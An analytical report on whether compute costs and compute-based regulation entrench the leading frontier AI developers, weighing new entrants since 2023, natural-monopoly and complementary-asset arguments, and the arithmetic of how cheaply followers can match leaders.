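# New frontier AI developers since 2023: do they show that compute entrenches the leaders?

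## What is in dispute, and who entered

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI models about as capable as any available at the time. Researching, training and running these models takes a great deal of computing power, or compute. At the start of 2023 only a handful of companies had enough compute, and the number looked likely to stay small. Since then several new companies have tried to join them, including xAI in the United States, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. Over the same period, the cost of training rose and governments began to write laws whose rules depend on how much compute is used.

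Observers disagree about what this shows. Some hold that compute still entrenches the leading developers, despite what newcomers have achieved at the margins. Others take the number of newcomers as a sign that the market is open. A middle view is that the frontier is open, but only to those who can raise very large sums. The same facts can support more than one of these views. *The Warring States Period*, a mid-2026 essay for investors, counts ten developers working at scale worldwide, several of them new, but denies that the barriers to entry have fallen.

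Part of the quarrel is about evidence and part of it is about words, so the words come first.

### Units of compute

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps databases of AI models and hardware, estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

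One can roughly check that figure by hand. According to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 peaks at 312 trillion operations per second in the number format common for training, so 25,000 of them could do at most about 6.4 × 10^25 operations in 95 days. Epoch AI's estimate is a third of that, which is reasonable because chips spend much of a run waiting for data or for one another. GPT-4's run was enormous for its day, but Lee (2025) calculates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 the largest single data centre could do more than twenty such runs in a month.

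Companies own or rent several kinds of chip, so adding them up requires a common unit. The H100-equivalent expresses a mixed fleet as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total peak speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the H100's peak as 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Dividing another chip's 8-bit peak by that figure gives its value in H100-equivalents. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents (Epoch AI, 2026). Amazon's Trainium2, a slower chip on which Anthropic relies heavily, counts as about two-thirds of an H100. The measure uses theoretical peak speeds, so it does not account for how well a company uses its chips.

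By this measure, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from about 100,000 two years earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The 90 per cent interval for the later figure is 1.25 to 2.19 million. It is wide because developers seldom disclose their chips, so Epoch AI has to estimate the number from electrical power.

The estimate covers compute that OpenAI uses. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little compute and rent from cloud companies. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind probably had the use of less than half of that. So a newcomer can reach the frontier without building data centres, but it needs a company willing to rent it chips and the money to pay for them.

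### Where the compute goes

The final training run produces the model that is named and released. Before that run, developers experiment with smaller trial runs, generate artificial training data, and train whole models that they never release. Afterwards, they run the finished model for its users, which is called inference.

The final training run is the best known of these costs, but a rather small one. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with 9.6 per cent going to final runs. Z.ai and MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers whose stock-market filings disclose their spending, had shares of 12.3 and 22.6 per cent respectively. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending, because they keep chips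 busier than experiments do.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development. If final training runs took the same share of research and development compute as in 2024, they used roughly a twentieth of OpenAI's total compute, but nobody outside the company knows whether that share held.

A newcomer that develops its own training methods must pay for experiments as well as the final training run, so the price of the final run badly understates the cost of entry. A newcomer that can learn from others what works may skip many of those experiments. Denain and Wu looked for evidence of this kind of learning, reasoning that developers behind the frontier should put a larger share of their research compute into final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern and Z.ai does not, and with data on only three companies, they leave the question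 open.

The uses of compute also compete with one another. Transformer reports an estimate by an Epoch AI researcher that, when OpenAI had around 500,000 chips, a single training run of 10^27 FLOP would have tied up about half of them for three months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve users and run experiments. A company with few users can more easily put all its chips into one big run, which is a small advantage of being new.

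### What it means to reach the frontier

In this report, the frontier is the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given date. A leader is a developer whose best model is at the frontier on that date. A follower matches the frontier of some months earlier, usually at lower cost. The lag is the time between a leader reaching a level of capability and another developer matching it. An entrant is a developer that was founded, or first became competitive in general-purpose models, after the start of 2023. An entrant can be a leader, a follower or neither.

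Epoch AI defines "frontier" differently. In its database, a model counts as frontier if it was among the top five by training compute when it came out, which is a test of size rather than ability. The choice of definition matters a good deal for questions such as whether any entrant has reached the frontier as of December 2026.

If reaching the frontier means having the best model, the new developers have not reached it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on an index that puts releases from different years on one scale. On December 3, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, the highest of any open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run).

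If it means matching the best of six months ago, the answer is yes, with room to spare. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's level only 93 days before. (Raschka could compare only public models, and the leaders may have had stronger ones in private for some time.)

If it means training at the largest scale, the answer is again yes, but for a different company, xAI. Its Grok-3, from February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP. Its successor, Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, was still the largest known run in Epoch AI's records in July 2026. Other runs may have been larger, because the leaders have disclosed little about their training since early 2025. That same summer, *The Warring States Period* judged the newer Grok 4.5 good enough to put xAI back in the race, though "not a true frontier model".

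DeepSeek shows the reverse pattern. Its R1 model was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, but DeepSeek has no model among the 33 that Epoch AI had identified by mid-2025 as trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. The definitions above measure entry by ability. Measuring it by training compute instead would leave out DeepSeek and make xAI look more impressive.

### Costs and rules

A barrier to entry is a cost or obstacle that a newcomer must overcome to compete with firms already in a market. Economists disagree about how broad this definition should be. George Stigler counted only costs that newcomers bear and established firms do not. By that standard, an expensive training run is not a barrier, since OpenAI had to pay for its own. The broader definition is better here because the question is whether newcomers can enter, and the expense of a training run can keep them out even if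 established firms once paid a similar amount.

Entrenchment is a stronger condition than a barrier to entry. It means that today's leaders keep their position because others cannot get what they need to challenge them. Even a very high barrier does not entrench the leaders if enough challengers can overcome it.

Two claims about entrenchment often travel together, and they need different evidence.

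One argument is that the cost of compute entrenches the leaders. Radical Ventures, an investor in new AI companies, recalls that in the period after ChatGPT's release, it seemed that the capital required was beyond any start-up, that a few companies had gathered most of the talent, and that each of the hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), had partnered with a chosen laboratory. This argument would apply equally if there were no AI regulation.

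The other claim is that rules based on compute entrench the leaders. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law places duties on a model's developer. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents. The worry is that young companies, unlike rich ones, cannot afford the lawyers and testing staff needed to comply, so a law aimed at the leaders ends up protecting them from competition.

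A start-up that gives up because it cannot pay for chips is evidence for the claim about costs but has no bearing on the claim about rules. Evidence for the claim about rules would be a developer that kept its training run just under the regulatory threshold, kept its model out of Europe, or never started because of the paperwork.

Reaching the frontier gets more expensive as training runs grow, while crossing a fixed compute threshold gets cheaper as chips improve. Extrapolating from current trends, Epoch AI expects around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Followers will therefore eventually cross thresholds that only leaders once crossed. Mistral Large, at an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, was already just over the European threshold.

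American limits on chip exports to China do not fit neatly under either claim. They are rules, but they work by making compute scarce for Chinese developers, including some of the most successful entrants.

### Leaders and entrants

OpenAI led at the start of 2023. It had launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and had GPT-4 nearly ready for release. Google, the closest rival, had trained PaLM, a very large language model, in 2022, and its parent company also owned DeepMind, then a separate laboratory. Google did not offer the public a chatbot until March 2023.

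The table lists the main entrants since then. For developers of open-weight models, the first notable model is the earliest one in the timeline of key releases in Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026), prepared for a lecture at Harvard. This makes Moonshot's entry look later than it was, because its Kimi chatbot had been running in China since 2023.

| Entrant | Founded | Country | First notable model |
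|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | March 2023 | United States | Grok-1 (November 2023) |
| Moonshot AI | March 2023 | China | Kimi K2 (July 2025) |
| Mistral AI | April 2023 | France | Mistral 7B (September 2023) |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | China | DeepSeek V2 (May 2024) |
| Reflection AI | 2024 | United States | None in Lambert's timeline |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | United States | None known |
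| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | United States | Inkling (July 2026) |
| Flapping Airplanes | Late 2025 | United States | None known |
| Ineffable Intelligence | November 2025 | United Kingdom | None known |
| Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) | Winter 2025–26 | France | None known |
| Mirendil | June 2026 (launch) | United States | None known |
| Discovery Loop | August 2026 | United States | None known |

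xAI has been part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX since February 2026, and some sources now call it SpaceXAI. Well-known researchers lead many of the later companies. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, announced Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, as Radical Ventures recounts. Mira Murati, who left OpenAI that September, announced Thinking Machines the following year, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025). Its Inkling model came out on July 15, 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, one day before Moonshot's Kimi K3.

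It is not always clear which laboratories date from 2026. Company records that Fortune (2026) consulted show that a tech investor set up Ineffable Intelligence in November 2025, and that David Silver, the DeepMind researcher who now runs it, became a director only in January. According to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026), AMI, the start-up of the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, was less than three months old on March 10, 2026. Mirendil and Discovery Loop clearly date from 2026. *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (Rojas, 2026) dates Mirendil to June, and Dean (2026) writes in *Our Seed Round* that he and three colleagues founded Discovery Loop in August.

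The length of the table makes the case for open entry look slightly stronger than it is. More than half of these companies have no notable model, and a start-up without one is evidence that investors will fund an attempt, not that the attempt can work. Some of the companies also have somewhat different aims. AMI wants to build systems that cope with the physical world better than products like ChatGPT do, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* that Flapping Airplanes is seeking methods that need less data and less compute.

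Leaving out Anthropic is the most consequential choice in the table. Former OpenAI executives founded the company in 2021. It first released a Claude model to the public in March 2023, but it had trained a version in 2022 and held it back, so it was competitive before the cutoff. If the cutoff were two years earlier, Anthropic would count as an entrant, and by far the most successful one, with the best public model in the world at the end of 2026. This weakens any argument from the record since 2023 that newcomers cannot take the lead, because a company less than six years old has done so.

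Meta's case is simpler. It had run a large AI laboratory for a decade, had released a language model the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2022, and could pay for its chips with advertising revenue. Although it has since fallen behind and spent heavily to catch up, it is not a new entrant.

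## The view that compute costs entrench the leaders

The argument that a few firms will dominate AI is older than most of the companies in that table. The legal scholar Tejas Narechania made a version of it in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), before ChatGPT came out. In September 2023, when OpenAI was well ahead of everyone else, the economists Vipra and Korinek applied it to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, they concluded that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, while models behind the frontier would face intense competition.

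Vipra and Korinek also expected many followers, so the existence of followers is not by itself evidence against their conclusion.

### Natural monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several could. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reject the idea for AI, but they set out the formal condition clearly, following the economist William Baumol. Let C(Q) be the cost of producing a quantity Q. The market is a natural monopoly if, however two firms might divide the output between them,

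C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2).

Economists call a cost function with this property subadditive. The cost function is always subadditive for a product with a high fixed cost and a low, constant marginal cost (the cost of one more unit).

Suppose that training a model costs $1 billion, that the model stays useful for a year, and that serving each customer for that year costs $10. One firm with 100 million customers spends $2 billion, or $20 per customer. If two firms split those customers evenly, each spends $1.5 billion, or $30 per customer. The extra $1 billion in total spending pays for the second training run. That amount doesn't grow with the market, so it matters less in a larger one. With a billion customers, the cost per customer is $11 with one firm and $12 with two.

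Price competition makes things worse for the second firm. If both models are equally good, each firm gains by undercutting the other until the price reaches $10. That price covers only the cost of serving each customer, so each firm loses the whole $1 billion. Goldstein and Salib give the example of a factory that can make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. Anyone who foresees the price war has little reason to build a second one.

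Vipra and Korinek thought that foundation models fitted this pattern. Compute, data and skilled staff make training expensive, while each answer costs very little to produce. They also saw economies of scope, meaning that one firm can serve several markets more cheaply than separate firms can. The same model can plan a holiday and check code with only minor changes, so its developer can spread the cost of training over both. They noted that a single producer would in principle be most efficient, because rivals that train similar models duplicate one another's costs.

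They cited an estimate of over $100 million for training GPT-4 and a report that Microsoft had spent $1.2 billion on a supercomputer for OpenAI, but judged that sums like these would not deter entry for long. They expected the serious barrier to come with larger and more capable models. Because their claim was about future costs, the fact that some companies caught up with GPT-4 does not refute it.

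Two legal scholars, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), reached a similar conclusion by looking at what a model developer has to buy. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* divides the industry into layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Nvidia had somewhere between 80 and 95 per cent of the market for AI graphics chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured them, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, sold the machines needed to make the most advanced ones. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated cloud computing. Because developers depended on these few suppliers and training cost so much, Narechania and Sitaraman expected only one or a few foundation models to emerge in many fields.

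Proponents of this view doubted that open-weight models would stop compute costs from entrenching the leaders. Anyone can download such a model, but running it for millions of people requires the same chips and cloud services. The model's owner can also restrict its use. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, required Meta's approval for any application with more than 700 million users.

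All this is a good reason to expect few firms at the frontier, but a weaker reason to expect the same firms to stay there. A railway lasts for decades, but a frontier model is out of date within months, and the leader must then pay for another. In principle, a newcomer with enough money could build a better one. So even if frontier AI is a natural monopoly, the case for entrenchment needs a further reason why today's leaders would stay ahead.

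### Complementary assets

One possible reason is that the leaders, or their partners, control things that every developer needs. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, develop this argument from a 1986 paper by the economist David Teece, who asked why inventors so often fail to profit from their inventions. His answer depends on two conditions. Appropriability is how well a firm can keep control of the knowledge its innovations produce. Complementary assets are the other things a firm needs to make money from that knowledge, such as factories or a sales network. If knowledge spreads easily but a few firms control the assets, those firms tend to profit from an innovation regardless of who came up with it.

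Azoulay and colleagues think generative AI is in roughly this position. They do not expect patents or secrecy to keep innovative competitors out for long. They point out that Google, Meta and Amazon came to dominate search, social networking and online shopping even though competitors understood their technology well.

They list six complementary assets:

- computing infrastructure
- the ability to serve a model to many users
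- procedures for safety and governance
- benchmarks and other measures of performance
- large stocks of non-public training data
- data network effects, which arise when people's use of a model produces information that improves it

A newcomer that cannot get these on reasonable terms can still build an application on another company's model, as smartphone app makers do on operating systems they don't control. Azoulay and colleagues predict that most newcomers will end up doing this. They suggest that the best hope of avoiding it is a "rogue" technology giant that gives its models away to weaken its rivals, and their candidate was Meta.

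Distribution works in the same way, though it is not a separate item on the list. Vipra and Korinek observed in 2023 that Microsoft and Google were adding AI to their office software and each planned to charge businesses $30 per user per month for it. A start-up with an equally good model would have to persuade the same businesses to buy a separate product.

It is less clear whom these assets entrench. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so the assets protect the hyperscalers more directly than they protect the leading developers. A year later, Korinek and Vipra made this point about OpenAI in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), noting that Microsoft was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while also building competing models, which gave it considerable leverage. OpenAI also had some leverage over investors. In its October 2024 funding round, it required them to agree not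 to invest in its rivals.

### Copying and scaling

A newcomer might hope to get around the cost of compute with a better idea, as Flapping Airplanes is trying to do by looking for methods that need much less of it. Since 2025, some participants in online debates about AI have argued that even a very good idea would not be enough.

They argue that a technique that gets more out of a small amount of compute will usually get even more out of a large amount. An efficient new method therefore helps the developer with the most compute at least as much as it helps its inventor. Nothing ties the leaders to their old methods, so they can adopt the new one. After OpenAI's o1 model showed in 2024 what developers could achieve by training models to reason at length before answering, the other major developers quickly did the same.

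The inventor, meanwhile, has to find compute. A one-gigawatt data-centre campus costs around $45 billion, including chips, and takes one to two years to build. Even a newcomer with a government's budget would have to wait that long, and by then the leaders would have used its technique on a larger scale. A five-gigawatt campus would cost around $200 billion and be no quicker to build.

This argument fits well with Teece's framework. Ideas are much easier to copy than data centres, so the owners of data centres gain most from new ideas. The argument also does not depend on natural monopoly, since half a dozen leaders could all copy a newcomer and stay ahead of it.

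Reasoning models support only part of this argument, however. OpenAI was a leader when it developed o1, and DeepSeek, an entrant with far less compute, released a comparable model a few months later. That is good evidence that techniques spread fast, but this one spread from a leader to a follower. Goldstein and Salib base their reply on this, arguing that it is cheap to match the best model six months late. The delay is also shorter for a newcomer that can rent a finished data centre, provided the owner has not already promised it to someone else.

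Sitaraman, who holds this view, acknowledged in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* that DeepSeek, a small Chinese firm, had matched or beaten the American giants with a fraction of their resources. But Marty and Warin (2025), in *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI*, argue that more efficient designs reduce the need for compute at the margin and leave the advantages of scale in place. They borrow competition law's idea of a "quasi-essential" facility, which a rival can do without only by offering customers a less attractive product. If they are right, a developer with little compute can enter the market but will struggle to lead it.

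### How a lead could grow

The arguments above are reasons a newcomer would find it hard to overtake the leaders. Some proponents also argue that the gap could widen.

In the simplest mechanism, more compute makes a better model, a better model brings in more customers and investment, and the developer spends the proceeds on more compute. Scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves as its developer uses more compute in training, make the first step fairly predictable. Vipra and Korinek relied on research on these laws in 2023, and in their later paper they added that this predictability makes large investments less risky.

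Data could produce a similar loop. Narechania and Sitaraman stress that the first product on the market collects new data from customers before any competitor can, and that this data improves its answers, which attracts more customers. Korinek and Vipra give the idea less weight because they think that user data is not the main source of improvement in foundation models, and that one ChatGPT user gains little when another signs up. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who found that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind if the value of additional data falls quickly enough.

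Korinek and Vipra worry more about what they call an intelligence feedback loop. AI models help write the software that developers use to build the next model, so a laboratory with a better internal model than its competitors should make faster progress on the next one. When they wrote, Google had just said that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. If progress does not become harder too quickly, the leading laboratory could keep extending its lead. In the extreme case, a model that improved itself without human help could leave its developer with a very large monopoly.

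The financial loop works only if a better model brings in more money than it costs, which it would not do in the price war described above. Leaders would then depend on investors to fund their next data centre, and those investors could back a newcomer instead. The intelligence loop could operate even without profits, provided that the leader kept its best models to itself or at least used them before anyone else did.

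### What Korinek and Vipra changed their minds about

Korinek and Vipra noted that the market changed quickly after September 2023. Their first draft said that GPT-4 had a large technical lead and OpenAI had most of the business. By November 2024, they counted 16 laboratories with models that beat the original GPT-4 on LMSYS, a public leaderboard that ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer.

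| Developer | Best model in November 2024 | LMSYS score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-4o | 1340 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1303 |
| xAI | Grok-2 | 1290 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1286 |

The scores work like chess ratings. By the formula that Korinek and Vipra give, OpenAI's lead of 37 points over Google meant that people would prefer OpenAI's answer about 55 per cent of the time. They would prefer the newer OpenAI model's answer to that of the original GPT-4, which scored 1186, 71 per cent of the time. OpenAI had improved on its own earlier model by much more than it led any of its three closest rivals.

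OpenAI had also cut the price of a given amount of output by 92 per cent in less than 20 months, and many observers thought that the leading laboratories were barely covering the cost of running their models. Korinek and Vipra compared this to a price war in which firms with identical products drive prices down to marginal cost. They were also struck by xAI, which reached third place within 17 months of its founding. In their view, this showed that the frontier was contestable "for someone willing to spend the requisite amounts".

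They conceded that if competition stayed this fierce, there would be little reason to worry about concentration. But they saw a plausible risk that it would not last, and they left open whether AI would end up with one dominant firm or many providers. One reason for concern was the history of online platforms. Many of those markets also began with a first mover, followed by a rush of entrants and years of heavy losses. Eventually the losses became unsustainable, and the one or few firms that survived earned monopoly profits. The hope of those profits had drawn so many entrants. A crowded market in 2024 could therefore be an early stage of the same process.

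Rising costs were another concern. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier models had roughly tripled each year, and they reason that a market of a given size can support fewer developers as training becomes more expensive. In the example above, suppose that 100 million customers pay $30 each and that $2 billion is left after the cost of serving them. That is enough to pay for two developers' training runs at $1 billion each. If the cost of a training run triples to $3 billion, the $2 billion is not enough to pay for one.

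The market would have to grow by half to support even one developer, and triple to support two. Korinek and Vipra accepted that it might grow that much, since better models are useful for more things. They thought it unclear whether costs or expected profits would rise faster. But they suggested that this financial pressure had already played an important part in several deals of 2024, including Microsoft's hiring of the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection.

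The commercial figures gave some support to their caution. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which used OpenAI's models, together had 69 per cent of spending on generative AI, against 7 per cent for Google. A year later, rivals had nearly matched OpenAI's models, but OpenAI still had a significant lead in users and revenue, so customers were evidently switching more slowly than rivals were catching up.

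The revision is candid and the comparison with platforms is reasonable, but the revision makes the thesis harder to test. A market with one clear leader supported the thesis in 2023, yet it was also compatible with the many close competitors of 2024. Korinek and Vipra present a shake-out as a risk without giving a date, so continued competition cannot refute their thesis.

### What to expect if the view is right

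Even without a date, the arguments have consequences that one can check against the record since 2023.

If this view is right, few entrants should reach the frontier, and fewer with each generation of models. Most should settle for following the leaders, move into applications, or become part of a larger company. Several ordinary start-ups reaching the frontier and staying there would be strong evidence against the view. A single entrant with an extraordinarily rich backer would be much weaker evidence, since the view is about cost.

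If feedback loops entrench the leaders, followers should take longer and longer to match them. The natural monopoly argument does not imply this, because it is compatible with a steady gap between an expensive frontier and a cheap market behind it. If followers keep matching the leaders after about the same number of months, the feedback loops are probably weaker than their proponents think, or something else is cancelling them out.

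Finally, if the view is right, compute should become more concentrated, although the arguments differ on where. If the leaders' advantage comes from complementary assets, the hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute should rise. If it comes from the financial loop, the share that the leading developers use should rise, whoever owns the chips. OpenAI's compute grew 17-fold in two years, but its share rose only if the world's total grew more slowly.

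## The view that new entry shows an open market

Goldstein and Salib accept most of the facts behind the case for entrenchment, including the high cost of training and the small number of companies at the frontier. But they deny that this gives those companies much market power. They argue that a follower can offer an equally good model about six months later for a fraction of the cost, so a leader that overcharges will soon lose its customers.

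*The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't*, an article on the law-and-economics blog Truth on the Market, reaches a similar conclusion from the lack of visible harm. It points out that after years of investigations by regulators, lasting market power in AI markets remains hard to find. Goldstein and Salib's essay is the better test of the view because it also tries to explain why the market should stay competitive.

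### Signs of competition

The leaders compete with one another. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI could each plausibly claim to have had the best model at some point since 2023. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (word fragments) for its o3 model, but $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5, released in August 2025.

Goldstein and Salib also recall that Google looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017. It had just invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and had plenty of money and computers. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. This is good evidence that an incumbent with such advantages can lose its lead. It is weaker evidence about entry now, because OpenAI established itself when leading models were much cheaper to train. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite an estimate that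 training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million.

Today's training costs may still be small compared with the market. Goldstein and Salib suggest that training GPT-5 cost $1 billion, serving ChatGPT's users cost about $5 billion, and OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was over $13 billion. The training run comes to about $1.10 for each of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, so a second company could duplicate it without wasting much. These figures leave out most research and development, which costs far more than the final training run. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the leading companies lose money and think the main reason is spending on research and growth.

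They add that AI models are not interchangeable. Some people prefer Claude's manner or the code it writes, others prefer ChatGPT, and some pay for both. These preferences make a ruinous price war between two companies with equally good models less likely, so more than one company could recover its training costs.

Goldstein and Salib agree that the markets for chips and cloud computing look more concentrated than the market for models, but their essay deals only with models. It therefore does not answer the argument from complementary assets.

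### Why following costs less

Part of the explanation is that models improve slowly as developers add compute. Scaling laws usually measure performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts text. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use this version:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here C is training compute in FLOP, and 1.7 is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used. A run of 10^26 FLOP gives a loss of 1.80, and a run a tenth of that size gives 1.84. So a developer can use a tenth of the compute and still train a model that predicts text almost as well. But halving the part of the loss that compute can remove takes nearly 90 times as much compute.

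Training methods also keep improving. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which analysed 231 models, found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. Goldstein and Salib rely on this finding and argue that if the cost of laying track had fallen that fast in the nineteenth century, a second railway company could have arrived a few years after the first and competed on price.

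People who hold this view use DeepSeek's V3 as their main example. It outperformed GPT-4 and cost just over $5 million to train, against more than $100 million for GPT-4. They say DeepSeek took just a year to do this, but V3 came out about 21 months after GPT-4. They admit in a footnote that the $5 million leaves out research, but reply that OpenAI's figure does too, and that anyone can now train a similar model for about $5 million.

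The essay also cites a much lower training cost of $294,000, from a Reuters headline about DeepSeek's "hit AI model". That sum reportedly covers only the last stage of training, in which DeepSeek turned V3 into its reasoning model R1. A newcomer starting from nothing would first have to train something like V3, which costs about 17 times as much. The mistake has little effect on the main argument, which uses the cost of V3 and leaves the lower figure in a footnote.

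### The arithmetic of following

Suppose that the compute in leading training runs grows g-fold a year, and that compute efficiency grows e-fold a year. If a leader trains a model with compute C, a follower that matches it L years later needs

C / e^L.

By then, the leader's latest run uses g^L × C. The follower's run is therefore 1/(ge)^L of the leader's latest one.

If the leader's training compute grows 4.5-fold a year (g = 4.5) and the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three a year (e = 3), a follower half a year behind needs 58 per cent of the compute used in the run it is matching. That is 27 per cent of the compute in the leader's new run. Following six months behind therefore costs less than leading, but it is still expensive.

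Current estimates of g are slightly higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth of frontier training compute at 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of 4 to 6.

The value of e is much less certain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3 from the falling prices of open-weight models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that estimates based on training and on prices roughly agree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6. But much of this evidence covers only the initial stage of training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10 for all stages together, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50.

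Followers may do better still, because they know that a result is possible and can train on the leader's outputs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the least compute that any developer had used to reach a given score. Between 2023 and 2025, that minimum fell by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how the results are averaged. Commenters on the full post objected that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on tests, and that reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use. The author's overall forecast for the following year was a factor of about 20, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

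The table shows what a follower needs if g is 5.

| Efficiency gain per year (e) | Lag | Share of the run it matches | Share of the leader's new run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6 months | 58% | 26% |
| 3-fold | 12 months | 33% | 7% |
| 10-fold | 6 months | 32% | 14% |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 10% | 2% |
| 20-fold | 6 months | 22% | 10% |
| 20-fold | 12 months | 5% | 1% |

So following takes less compute than leading at any of these rates, and much less if efficiency improves quickly. But a follower that keeps the same lag needs a constant share of the leader's compute, which grows 5-fold a year, so its own compute must also grow 5-fold a year. Faster progress in efficiency makes the share smaller but does not change how quickly the follower's needs grow.

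The same is true in dollars. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of frontier training runs is growing 3.5-fold a year. Suppose a leader's run costs $1 billion today and a follower six months behind pays 26 per cent of that, or $260 million. If the trend continued for three years, the leader would pay about $43 billion and the follower about $11 billion.

A follower could instead keep its budget flat and let the lag grow. AI chip performance per dollar has improved about 1.49-fold a year since 2023, so a flat budget buys more compute each year, but not 5 times more. With e at 3, the follower would fall a further five months behind every year. If it started six months behind, after three years it would be about 22 months behind with e at 3, or about 17 months behind with e at 10.

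All of this assumes steady trends, but one source of growth in training compute may soon end. Developers have been making their training runs about 1.4 times longer each year, and there is little point in a run longer than about nine months. Epoch AI expects them to reach that limit around 2027. Unless leaders made up for it with more chips, followers' costs would then rise more slowly too. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* finds that the lag also moves in cycles, growing when a leader jumps ahead with a new method and shrinking as others work out how to copy it. Copying is unlikely to close the gap completely, because even a follower that learned the leader's methods on the day of release would still need perhaps three months for training, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out.

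Small developers may also gain less from better methods than the average suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an earlier estimate that algorithms improved 22,000-fold over a decade with the gain for runs of only 10^16 FLOP, which could be as little as 20-fold because the most important improvements work better at larger scales. This should matter less to a follower with a quarter of the leader's compute than to one with a thousandth.

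Pilz and colleagues had described the general pattern in 2023. Greater efficiency lets more developers reach a given level of performance (the access effect) and lets each developer get more from the same budget (the performance effect). The access effect can be large. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But the performance effect also helps the biggest spenders, so they keep reaching new capabilities first unless performance hits a ceiling.

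Goldstein and Salib are therefore right that almost any capability eventually becomes cheap to reproduce. They also expect fast followers to keep competing with the leaders indefinitely, but this is less certain because it requires companies whose budgets grow about as fast as the leaders', and there may be fewer such companies each year.

### How good is nearly as good?

A follower's growing lag would matter less if customers stopped noticing the difference between its models and the leader's, which Gundlach and colleagues argue could happen. They compare a leader that multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year with a developer that never spends more than $1,000 on training. Both benefit from better chips and methods. By their formula, the difference in loss between the two models grows for a little over three years and then shrinks towards zero.

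This is compatible with a growing lag. On the same assumptions, the poorer developer falls almost six months further behind each year, but each month of the leader's progress makes less difference to the loss. The paper's data on real models are inconclusive. Cheap models seem to be catching up with expensive ones, but small models don't seem to be catching up with large ones.

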